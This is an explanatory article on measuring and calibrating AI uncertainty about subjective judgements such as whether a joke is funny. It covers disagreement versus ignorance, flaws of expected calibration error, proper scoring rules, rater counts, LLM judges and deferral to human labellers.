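# Calibrating AI uncertainty on subjective judgements and deciding when to ask human labellers

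## What does it mean for an AI to be uncertain about a matter of taste?

A subjective judgement is one for which people's own reactions are the only standard, such as whether a joke is funny, whether a comment is offensive or which of two paragraphs reads better. AI systems now make many such judgements, mostly in place of the people whose reactions they are built to predict, and they can attach a probability to each one. Somebody has to check whether those probabilities are reliable and decide which cases should still go to a person. Engineers have worked on such problems since the 1950s for questions with an answer key, such as which letter a smudged character is. Matters of taste have no answer key, so it is not obvious what a confidence of 80% would refer to.

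### One joke, three confidences

Suppose a newsletter editor wants an AI to predict how 100,000 subscribers will react to jokes, and 60% of them would find a particular joke funny. The subscribers are the *pool*, the group of people whose judgements the AI has to predict or stand in for. The 60/40 split is the *pool distribution*, the share of the pool that would give each possible label to the item. If the AI predicts this split exactly, how confident should it be that the joke is funny?

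Suppose 60,000 of 100,000 subscribers find a joke funny, and an editor asks an AI whether it is funny. If the editor means whether most subscribers find it funny, the AI's confidence should be close to 1. If the editor means whether a randomly chosen subscriber will find it funny, it should be 0.6. If the editor means one particular subscriber, Maria, the right confidence depends on what the AI knows about her, and is again 0.6 if it knows nothing. But suppose the joke is a pun, half the subscribers like puns, and 90% of those who like puns find it funny, compared with 30% of the rest. The average is still 60%, but the AI's confidence should now be 0.9 if it knows Maria likes puns and 0.3 if it knows she doesn't.

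Real datasets almost never include ratings from the whole pool. A handful of people rate each item, and the dataset's makers usually keep only the label that most of them chose, the *voted label*. For the 60/40 joke, this label is less reliable than it looks. Three randomly drawn raters will produce the voted label "funny" only about 65% of the time, five raters about 68%, and it takes around a hundred to reach 98%. A *soft label* instead keeps the shares of the votes, so two "funny" votes out of three become 0.67 funny and 0.33 not funny. With three raters a soft label is coarse (it can never be 0.6), but it still records the disagreement.

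Splits like this are common. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses three datasets in which three to six people labelled each text. On average, the most popular label got 76% of the votes for sarcasm, 75% for positive or negative sentiment and 83% for offensiveness. Agreement is often lower for humour, where people agree moderately on whether something is a joke but hardly at all on how funny it is. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) reports agreement of 0.57 on whether a tweet is humorous, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.16 on how funny it is. Even among the eleven most active annotators, who each gave more than a thousand ratings, agreement on funniness was only 0.26. *ExPUNations* (2022), a dataset of annotated puns, has the same pattern.

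### Calibration needs an event

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predictions come true. In the standard example, given in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024), a system that makes 100 predictions with probability 0.9 should get 90 of them right.

On matters of taste, whether an AI is well calibrated depends on what counts as the right answer. Suppose each of 100 jokes is funny to 60% of subscribers, and an AI answers "funny, 0.6" every time. If each answer is checked against a randomly drawn subscriber, the AI will be right about 60 times, which is perfect calibration. If the answers are checked against the majority view, it will be right all 100 times, so it looks underconfident by 40 percentage points. An AI that answered "funny, 0.99" would be almost perfectly calibrated against the majority view but overconfident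 by 39 percentage points about individuals.

Baan and colleagues show that researchers switch between these readings when they explain calibration. In one explanation they quote, an event with 70% probability must occur 70% of the time. The "event" could be a person choosing that label, or the model's prediction matching the label on file. The usual formula for calibration error uses the second meaning, since it compares the model's confidence with how often its predictions are judged correct. Whether the probabilities for one item match the shares of people who choose each label has to be checked separately. Baan and colleagues want to know both the chance that the model is wrong and the spread of human opinion, and they argue that a single set of probabilities is poorly suited to representing both.

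### Disagreement and ignorance

Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.5 that the next subscriber will laugh at a new joke. It might have good evidence that about half of subscribers will laugh. Or the joke might depend on a football song the AI knows nothing about, so that either every subscriber will laugh or none will, with even odds. In both cases 0.5 is the correct probability for the next subscriber. But phoning one subscriber would show whether all the others will laugh at the football joke, while it would barely change the AI's estimate for the other joke.

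The spread in the pool's own judgements is *disagreement*, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. The model's lack of knowledge of the pool distribution is *ignorance*, or epistemic uncertainty. A short formula separates them. Let p be the unknown share of the pool that would laugh and m the AI's average estimate of p. The variance of the next yes-or-no rating is then

m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p),

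where E stands for the average over everything the AI considers possible. The first term on the right is the disagreement that the AI expects, and Var(p), the uncertainty about the share itself, is the ignorance. For the evenly split joke the sum is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. For the football joke it is 0.25 = 0 + 0.25. The totals are identical, which is why a single probability cannot tell the editor which joke needs the phone call.

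Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, makes the same split for an *LLM judge*, a large language model that rates or compares outputs in place of human raters, but uses entropy instead of variance. Lail treats a label as a rating from a randomly chosen member of the pool, and the judge's error as the distance between the distribution of labels it predicts and the real one. A judge that predicts 60/40 for the 60/40 joke therefore has no error, even though the next rating is still uncertain.

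Collecting more labels reduces an AI's uncertainty about how opinion is divided, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement itself. Suppose 60% of subscribers would laugh at a joke. With ten random ratings, the AI can estimate that share with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The standard error falls to about 5 points with a hundred ratings and 1.5 with a thousand. Even after a thousand ratings, there is still about a 40% chance that the next subscriber won't laugh.

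For *We Are Humor Beings* (2015), ten online workers rated the funniness of each cartoon scene from 1 to 5. The researchers split the raters into two groups and compared the groups' average scores. The averages matched better as the groups grew, but the improvement was levelling off, so the researchers concluded that ten ratings give a reliable average. Individual raters still disagreed, with a standard deviation of 1.09 among the ten ratings of a funny scene.

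Disagreement does make the average rating more expensive to estimate precisely, though. *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020), a competition on rating edited news headlines for humour, included two joke versions of the same headline. Judges' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9 for the version with "puppies" and 0.4 for the version with "pennies". The organisers noted that more judges would have made the "puppies" score more reliable but would have cost more. By the standard error formula, the "puppies" version would need about five times as many judges as the "pennies" version for an equally precise average.

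Whether the variance in ratings reflects disagreement or ignorance also depends on the question. Across the whole newsletter, the variance of a rating of the 60/40 joke is 0.24. Knowing who likes puns accounts for 0.09 of it, leaving 0.15. If an editor cares about the whole pool, all 0.24 is disagreement, and more ratings won't reduce it. But some of it is ignorance if the editor cares about Maria in particular, because the AI could find out whether she likes puns.

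### Standing in for human raters

All this matters in practice because human opinions are slow and expensive to collect, and developers need many of them, both to train models and to check their outputs. A program can verify code or arithmetic, but only people can supply the standard for whether a reply is tactful or a story is dull, so developers use LLM judges to imitate human judgements.

How well that works is in dispute. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) surveys earlier studies and reports that well-prompted judges match or exceed the rate at which humans agree with each other. In one of those studies, the language model GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus on chatbot answers more often than individual human raters did. This is an achievement, but it implies little about uncertainty, as the joke shows. A judge that always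 reports the majority view agrees with the consensus on every 60/40 joke, while a random subscriber agrees 60% of the time. The judge could therefore outperform individual humans without detecting that 40% of them didn't find the joke funny.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding check on 18 current models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Their test takes three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether the panel still agrees about as well as before, allowing disagreement to grow by at most a tenth. With a standard step-by-step prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 35%. Counting a pass with any of up to five prompting methods raised this to 47%, but that figure is generous because it gives each model several tries. All the models passed on one dataset, and none passed on those for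 persuasion or hate speech. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method.

Passing the test does not show that an LLM represents every group of raters. Omar and colleagues designed the test around the signal that raters share, and in their simulations an LLM that copied the larger of two camps passed at high rates, whatever the smaller camp thought. They offer separate variants for researchers who want each camp represented. Hiring better-qualified raters does not remove the difficulty, because experts disagree too. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats their disagreement as part of what an evaluator has to understand, not merely as a fault in the data.

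Lu and colleagues argue that training only on voted labels also tends to make models overconfident on exactly the items that split people. If such a model serves as a judge, anyone who uses its confidence to decide what a human should review will see few warnings where opinions are most divided.

### Handing a case to a person

*Deferral* means passing an item to a human instead of accepting the AI's judgement. (Passing it to a stronger model is *escalation to a model*.) *Coverage* is the share of items that the AI decides itself. If the editor gives it 1,000 jokes and it defers on 150, coverage is 85%. Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on what a human answer costs, how much harm a mistake would do, and what the editor wants to know. If the editor wants to know Maria's opinion of a joke, asking her settles the question. But if the AI already knows that subscribers split 60/40 on the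 joke, asking one of them at random tells the editor almost nothing, and taking the reply as the majority's view will be wrong 40% of the time.

The idea of letting a machine decline a case goes back at least to Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), which treated the reading of blurred printed characters as a decision problem and looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then worked out the best rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections. Rejecting more characters reduces mistakes but leaves more for somebody else to read.

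*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for rejecting an item. In novelty rejection, the item is unlike anything in the training data. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right relation between item and label. Novelty is a form of ignorance, but ambiguity only roughly matches disagreement, because it also covers cases where the model is too simple for the pattern. A larger difference from Chow's setting is that a clerk can usually identify a blurred "8", while a person who looks at the 60/40 joke can only add one more opinion.

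*Predicting Slow Judgments* describes a 2017 and 2018 project by Ought, a research organisation, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to predict human judgements that take time and research. The partners wanted systems whose predictions stay well calibrated in unfamiliar situations, and which could then ask a human for guidance or fall back on a safe action. They saw this as a small-scale version of a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They thought fast systems that imitate careful human judgement should "know what they know".

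In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) hoped to use many quick judgements to predict a few slow ones, since a careful judgement might take hours. They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people, who made rough numerical estimates and judged whether political statements were true. In the estimation task, people answered within 15 seconds, could revise their answer over the next minute, and then had another three minutes.

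The researchers acknowledge that the dataset failed. Slow answers differed too little from fast ones, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. On the political statements, the best method ignored who was answering and reached a mean squared error of 0.123, compared with 0.137 for guessing 50% every time. Both tasks had factual answers, although Ought had told volunteers that the goal was to predict human preferences after deliberation. A third task did concern preferences, asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work. Too few volunteers took part for the team to use it, so the project left its aim untested on matters of taste.

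Researchers in language processing have questioned whether every item has a single correct label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that a single correct label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?". Plank's term *human label variation* covers plausible differences between raters, whether they come from ambiguity, subjectivity or several acceptable answers. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, though they clearly can when people rate jokes.

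Plank acknowledges that some stray labels are errors. Some raters misread the item or stop paying attention, and a few of the 40% who rejected the joke may have pressed the wrong button. She considers it an open problem to tell such errors from real differences, but throwing away the minority's votes discards the real differences along with the errors. She also found that most papers proposing ways to learn from human variation still scored their models against a single gold label, so a model would get no credit for learning the 60/40 split.

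## How is calibration measured when people disagree about the answer?

A model that learned the 60/40 split exactly would look badly miscalibrated under the most common measure of calibration.

### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers record the probability that the model gives its top answer on each item, then group items with similar probabilities into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, which is usually the share of top answers that match the voted label. Bins with more items count for more:

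ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the number of items overall.

For example, an AI might be 90% confident about 60 jokes and get 48 of them right (80%), and be 60% confident about another 40 and get 26 right (65%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

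*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this calculation is misleading when raters are divided. Earlier critics had mostly objected to the bins, because moving their edges changes the result, but Baan and colleagues objected to scoring the model against the voted label. They considered an oracle, a model that predicts exactly what share of the raters chose each label. Like the AI that answered "funny, 0.6" to 100 jokes, it matches the voted label every time, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is only that label's share of the votes. Its ECE is therefore the average share of raters who chose a different label. The oracle could reach an ECE of zero only by giving the voted label a probability of 1 every time, even when raters disagreed.

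### A test with 100 raters per item

To see how much this matters, Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a sentence-inference dataset with enough raters per item to estimate the real split reliably. Raters read a short context and a statement, and decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. People disagree about these judgements even though they aren't a matter of taste. Given the context "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and the statement "The woman is sewing", 35 out of 100 raters called the statement correct, 34 incorrect and 31 neither.

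ChaosNLI contains 100 new votes on each of 4,645 items, or 464,500 votes in all. The items come from older datasets and were chosen because no label had received more than three of five votes. ChaosNLI therefore contains more disagreement than a random sample would.

Baan and colleagues proposed three ways to compare a model's probabilities with the raters' votes on each item. *Entropy error* is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the raters' votes. Entropy is zero when one label has the whole share and highest when all labels have equal shares, so a negative error means the model's probabilities are less evenly spread than the votes. The measure ignores which label is ahead, so an AI that predicts 40/60 for the 60/40 joke has an entropy error of zero. The *ranking score* is the share of items on which the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the raters'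 votes. It ignores the size of the shares, so a prediction of 99/1 gets a perfect score on the 60/40 joke.

*Distribution distance* is the strictest of the three. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the AI's probability for each label and the share of raters who chose it. If the AI predicts 90/10 for the 60/40 joke, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, which means 30 percentage points of probability are on the wrong label.

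The researchers trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on one of the older datasets. They then tested it on the roughly 1,500 ChaosNLI items from the same source, both with and without *temperature scaling*, a standard fix for overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides all the model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, but the order of the labels stays the same.

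| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against voted label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Average distribution distance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Its score of 0.25 also reflects the raters' disagreement, since it means the leading label got 75% of the votes on average.

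Temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between the model's probabilities and the raters' split only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The method uses one temperature for every item, so it flattens the probabilities on statements that everyone agrees about as well as on contested ones. Baan and colleagues found fewer items with very large errors afterwards, but also fewer with almost no error. On average, the model went from being more decided than the raters to being less decided. They had picked the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items, so better tuning for ECE would not have helped. A temperature picked to match the raters' votes might have reduced the distance somewhat more.

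To put the distance of 0.22 in context, the researchers drew two panels of 20 votes per item from the 100 and treated each panel's shares as a model's predictions. The two panels had almost the same pattern of errors, with a divergence of 0.004 between them. The divergence from a panel's pattern to RoBERTa's was 0.69 before temperature scaling and 0.61 after. The comparison slightly favours the panels because their 20 votes were among the 100 used as the reference, but that can't explain such a large gap.

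### Voted labels and randomly drawn labels

One response is to keep ECE but check the model against individual raters. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish *voted-label ECE*, the usual kind, from *true-label ECE*. To compute true-label ECE, they draw a label at random for each item, in proportion to the raters' votes, and count the model's top answer as correct if it matches. They average the result over 100 rounds. "True label" is an odd name for one randomly drawn vote, but the measure suits an editor who wants to know how a randomly chosen subscriber will react. The oracle scores close to zero on it, as it should.

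Voted-label ECE and true-label ECE can move in opposite directions. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset of points in three clusters. Raters all agree about the two outer clusters, but in the middle one 70% choose one label and 30% choose another, so the voted label is always the 70% one. The researchers trained a small neural network on the voted labels, then used more voted labels to choose a temperature. Voted-label ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while true-label ECE rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Anyone who checked only voted-label ECE, the usual measure, would have concluded that the calibration had worked. Two other standard methods, Platt scaling and histogram binning, also lowered voted-label ECE and left true-label ECE at about 9.7%.

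The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. The voted label in the middle cluster never varies, so the fit to voted labels keeps improving as the network's confidence there approaches 1. Calibration brought the network almost to the point of putting 100% on the voted label everywhere. If the clusters are equally large, a network that did so would be overconfident by 30 points on a third of the items, for a true-label ECE of 10%.

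The same reasoning explains why the bias grows with disagreement. Calibration on voted labels pushes confidence towards 1 on every item, however the raters split. If the model's confidence is 0.97, it is 7 points too high when 90% of raters chose the leading label, 27 points too high when 70% did, and 42 points too high when 55% did. Tao and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that the model's confidence doesn't depend on how divided the raters are and that the leading label's share falls as their votes become more spread out. The proof also relies on confidence being close to 1. If a model's confidence were 0.9 on every item, the gap between its confidence and the leading label's share would shrink as that share fell from 100% to 90%, and grow only below 90%. On real data, the average error after temperature scaling still rose steadily with disagreement in three pairings of model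 and dataset, and on ChaosNLI it was between 19 and 25 points throughout.

Temperature scaling on voted labels did better in Tao and colleagues' tests than in the artificial example. It lowered true-label ECE in all eight pairings of model and dataset, four of which used simulated raters. For a RoBERTa model on ChaosNLI, ECE fell from 27.8% to 10.6%. The models started out so overconfident that even calibrating to the wrong target helped, but it didn't reduce their confidence enough. For an image classifier, voted labels led to a temperature of 2.03, while the raters' full votes led to 3.18. Most of the researchers' own methods calibrate against the raters' votes, although one uses only voted labels and softens them according to the model's confidence.

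### A model that scores zero and misses every joke

True-label ECE has its own weakness, which is that errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin. Suppose 85% of subscribers find each of 500 jokes funny, and 55% find each of another 500 funny. An AI predicts 0.70 for every joke, so all 1,000 land in the same bin. If each joke is checked against one random subscriber, about 0.85 × 500 + 0.55 × 500 = 700 of the 1,000 will be judged funny. This matches the AI's confidence, so its true-label ECE is zero apart from sampling noise, even though every prediction is off by 15 percentage points.

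If the AI can't tell the popular jokes from the divisive ones, 0.70 is the right probability that the next subscriber will laugh. ECE measures whether confidence is right on average across items with similar scores, so a model can do well by giving every item the same score. But an editor couldn't use this AI's identical scores to find the jokes that divide the readership.

Distribution distance reveals the problem, since it is 0.15 for every joke. But measuring it requires a good estimate of each joke's real share, which usually requires many raters. Another kind of score can detect the problem with one rater per joke.

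### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* assigns each prediction a penalty based on the predicted probability and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if no prediction has a lower average penalty than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other prediction has a higher one.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. If an AI predicts a probability q that a subscriber will laugh, the penalty is (1 − q)² if she laughs and q² if she doesn't. When the real share of people who would laugh is p, the expected penalty is

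p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only when q = p. For the 60/40 joke, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a prediction of 0.6, 0.33 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.40 for a prediction of 1.

*Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes misplaced certainty far more than the Brier score does. If an AI gives a joke a 99% chance of being funny and the subscriber doesn't laugh, the Brier penalty is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log loss is 4.6. Log loss has no maximum, so a model that is completely certain and wrong even once gets an infinite penalty.

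Both scores distinguish the AI that always predicts 0.70 from one that correctly predicts 0.85 and 0.55. The constant AI has an average Brier score of 0.21, while the accurate one scores 0.1875. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of 0.15, the gap between 0.70 and each correct prediction. An editor could estimate this difference by asking one random subscriber about each joke, given enough jokes. Tao and colleagues report both scores alongside ECE for this reason.

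But a single Brier score is hard to interpret because it includes the p(1 − p) term, which is the disagreement from the variance formula and which no model can remove. On the 1,000 jokes, 0.1875 is a perfect score, but on jokes that everyone agreed about it would be poor. With one rater per joke, the editor can tell which of two models is better on the same jokes but can't tell how far the better one is from perfect.

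A proper scoring rule also doesn't help if it scores predictions against the wrong outcome. If Brier or log loss is computed against voted labels, the best prediction is the probability that a panel's vote comes out a certain way. For the 60/40 joke, that probability rises from about 0.65 with three raters to 0.98 with a hundred, even though the joke and the subscribers are the same. So collecting more votes and then keeping only the winner can make calibration worse. Tao and colleagues saw a similar effect on images, where true-label ECE after ordinary temperature scaling went up as they used more votes per image.

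### Is distribution distance a proper score?

Baan and colleagues list it as an advantage of distribution distance that, unlike ECE, it is a proper scoring rule. That is easy to check for a single rater. If a subscriber laughs, the observed shares are 100/0, and the distance from a prediction of q is 1 − q. If she doesn't, the distance is q. For the 60/40 joke, the expected distance is

0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q,

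which keeps falling as q rises. The best prediction is therefore 1.

| Prediction for the 60/40 joke | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |

So the claim is wrong in the usual sense of the term, where the score depends on an observed outcome. With one rater per item, distribution distance favours the same overconfidence that Baan and colleagues set out to expose. This is because absolute differences are smallest at the median of the possible outcomes, which for a yes-or-no vote is the more common answer, whereas squared differences are smallest at the mean.

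The claim is partly right, because the distance from the pool's real shares is zero only for the right prediction, and more raters bring the observed shares closer to the real ones. With three raters, the prediction that minimises expected distance for the 60/40 joke is 0.67, the most typical share that three votes can produce. With a hundred raters, it is within about a percentage point of the real share, so this problem doesn't undermine the ChaosNLI results. But on a dataset with one to three raters per item, the same measure could lead a researcher to prefer the more overconfident of two models. Squared distance doesn't have this problem with any number of raters.

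### How many raters are enough?

Most datasets have much closer to three raters per item than a hundred. If a share p of all subscribers find a joke funny, the share among n random raters has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 60/40 joke, the standard error grows from 0.05 with a hundred raters to 0.11 with twenty and 0.22 with five. If three out of five raters find a joke funny, the share of all subscribers who do could easily be 40% or 80%.

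This noise makes good models look bad. Even a perfect prediction of 0.6 for the 60/40 joke has an average distribution distance of 0.17 from the votes of five raters, and 0.04 from the votes of a hundred. If a paper reports a distance of 0.2 on a dataset with five raters per item, most of that could be noise in the human votes.

Researchers can remove the sampling noise if they measure error as squared distance. The expected squared difference between a prediction q and the observed share s is (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share in the whole pool of raters and n is the number of votes. The last term is the noise. If each item has at least two votes, s(1 − s)/(n − 1) equals that term on average, so subtracting it from the observed squared difference gives an estimate of the model's squared distance from the pool. The estimate for a single item is very rough (with two raters, the correction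 is either 0 or 0.25), but the errors average out over thousands of items.

The number of raters needed therefore depends on what the ratings are for. One per item is enough to compare two models by Brier score, and two are enough to estimate the average squared distance between a model's predictions and the rater pool's distribution of ratings. Inspecting a model's errors item by item, as Baan and colleagues did on ChaosNLI, takes dozens. They recommend collecting several ratings per item for at least a small test set, and say the field needs a better understanding of how many are enough.

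More votes don't fix every problem. Some items were included in ChaosNLI because at most three of the original five raters agreed, yet all 100 new raters gave the same answer. One of these items pairs a context about a man running a marathon with the statement "There is a man running". If the new votes reflect the pool, the first raters probably made mistakes or differed from the later ones in some way. The standard error covers only chance variation in which raters are sampled, so it would be just as small for a hundred careless raters. Baan and colleagues also warn that one set of vote shares can hide several groups with different views, which raises the question of who should be in the pool.

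### Asking raters for a number

Collecting a hundred votes per item is too expensive for most projects. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024), in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, suggest asking each rater for more information instead. In their main example, raters give the probability that a statement is true, rather than choosing between correct, incorrect and neither. UNLI, an existing dataset of this kind, has only two or three ratings per item.

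To compare a model with these *scalar labels*, the researchers turn its probabilities into a single number. They give "correct" a value of 1, "neither" 0.2 and "incorrect" 0, which are roughly the average ratings people gave to items of each kind. A model that gives the three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56. The researchers can then measure how far this is from the human rating, or how often the model and the raters order two items differently.

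Jiang and colleagues compared results from scalar ratings with results from 100 votes per item on five models, including a baseline with an untrained classifier. To do this, they collected scalar ratings for the ChaosNLI items that UNLI didn't cover. Both scalar measures ranked the models in the same order as the full votes did. This is encouraging, but five models is not many, and some of their scores were far apart.

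They also prove that scalar comparisons can give a lower bound on a model's calibration error. If the numbers computed from a model's probabilities put many pairs of items in the wrong order, those probabilities can't be close to the real shares. In practice the bounds were loose. The best-calibrated model had an actual error of 14.4 points per label, but the bound was 8.4 points when based on the size of its errors and only 0.6 when based on its ordering of items. Scalar labels therefore seem more useful for ranking models than for certifying that one is well calibrated.

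Reducing a distribution to one number also loses information. A model that is certain of "neither" gets a value of 0.2, and so does one that gives "correct" 20% and "incorrect" 80%. Jiang and colleagues reply that few items have high shares of both "correct" and "incorrect", though the woman at the loom is one of them. This would be a bigger problem for humour, because an average rating of 0.5 could mean that everyone was mildly amused or that half the subscribers found the joke very funny and the rest not at all. An editor would want to know which. Keeping the individual ratings would help, but two or three of them give little information about the spread.

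### When one rater accepts two answers

Even a single rater may find more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study how this affects tests of LLM judges. Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, in which a rater must pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues propose *response sets*, in which raters tick every option they find reasonable.

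Suppose 30% of raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 30% think it clearly isn't, and 40% think either answer is reasonable. If that last group chooses "not toxic" when forced to pick, only 30% of raters will call the comment toxic, although 70% would accept that label. An LLM judge might view the comment exactly as the raters do but choose "toxic" when both answers seem reasonable, so its forced choices would differ greatly from theirs. Another judge might match the raters' forced choices perfectly but disagree with them about which answers are acceptable. A calibration test on forced choices would wrongly favour the second judge, even with a hundred raters per item.

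Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal the response sets, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the task has an option for every combination of acceptable answers. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add a "maybe" option for raters who find both answers reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with the extra option was as useful for choosing a judge as three without it.

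In the simulations, decisions to allow or remove content based on one rating per item differed on 30% of items from what the whole pool of raters would have decided. One rater per item is still enough to compare models by Brier score, because that comparison averages out the errors in individual ratings over thousands of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change the researchers tested.

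Forced-choice ratings record one label per rater and omit any other labels the rater would have accepted. In a case study on toxic online comments, Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume what share of the raters who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted that label. They compared five LLMs by how often each would make the same decision as the raters about whether to remove a comment. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge if at most 20% of those raters would have accepted "toxic", and Mistral Small was the best if 30% or more would have. The recorded ratings are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to choose between the two models.

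The published version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), extends the experiments to 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. In the worst case, judges chosen by the standard forced-choice approach performed 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

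## How can a model estimate its uncertainty about a subjective judgement?

At least six methods can estimate a language model's uncertainty without retraining it, but researchers have tested such methods mostly on questions with one correct answer. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan et al., 2025) reviewed 40 methods and the 22 benchmarks that appeared in at least two of the papers behind them. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested question answering or common sense. Only one, AmbigQA, deliberately included disagreement about the answer, and its questions are ambiguously worded rather than matters of taste. A method can therefore have good published results without having been tested on subjective judgements, such as whether a joke is funny.

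To compare the methods, suppose the newsletter editor tries each one on the 60/40 joke. All the model outputs for this joke are fictional.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the editor asks "Is this joke funny? Answer yes or no", she can look up the probabilities of the two answers. Suppose "yes" has 0.93 and "no" has 0.05, with the other 0.02 spread over irrelevant tokens. Dividing 0.93 by the total for the two answers, 0.98, gives a probability of 0.95 that the joke is funny.

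This takes only one short query, but many commercial models let users see only some of their token probabilities, or none. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, wanted full distributions of ratings from LLM judges but could get only the five likeliest tokens from OpenAI's models. That was enough for their purposes, because lower-ranked tokens often had probabilities below one in a million.

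The same method works for ratings on a scale. Developers usually keep the judge's most likely score and discard the other probabilities, but these contain some information about human opinion. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely score with the probability-weighted average, using pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, mostly because it produced fewer ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one dataset, and the averages picked the better answer in 72% of those ties. On a second dataset, where several people had judged some of the pairs, the average also came closer to the split in their votes. GPT-4o's mean squared error was 0.145 with the most likely score and 0.097 with the average.

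The editor's question is unclear about whether the 0.95 refers to the majority or to a random subscriber. That figure is reasonable for the majority but far too high for a random subscriber. Even with a clearer question, a token probability combines disagreement among subscribers and the model's ignorance in one number.

### Repeated samples

The editor could also ask the question 20 times, let the model pick its tokens at random according to their probabilities, and count the answers. If 19 of the 20 are "yes", the estimate is again 0.95. This works with any model that returns text, but takes 20 queries.

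For one-word answers, repeated queries add no information beyond the token probabilities. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, point out that if the prompt stays the same, the shares of the answers converge to those probabilities. Only the random draw of tokens varies between samples. The shares match the probabilities only at a temperature of 1. Users often set it lower, which makes the samples agree more than the probabilities imply. At a temperature of 0.7, probabilities of 60/40 produce answers in a ratio of about 64/36, and 90/10 becomes 96/4.

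Repeated samples can reveal more when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because each sample may follow a different argument.

### Asking the model for a number

*Stated confidence* is the simplest method. The editor asks how sure the model is that the joke is funny, and it replies "85%". This takes one query and works with any model. In principle, the stated confidence measures ignorance, since it should be lower when the model has less information. But it has the same problem as the token probability, because the question doesn't specify what would make the answer right.

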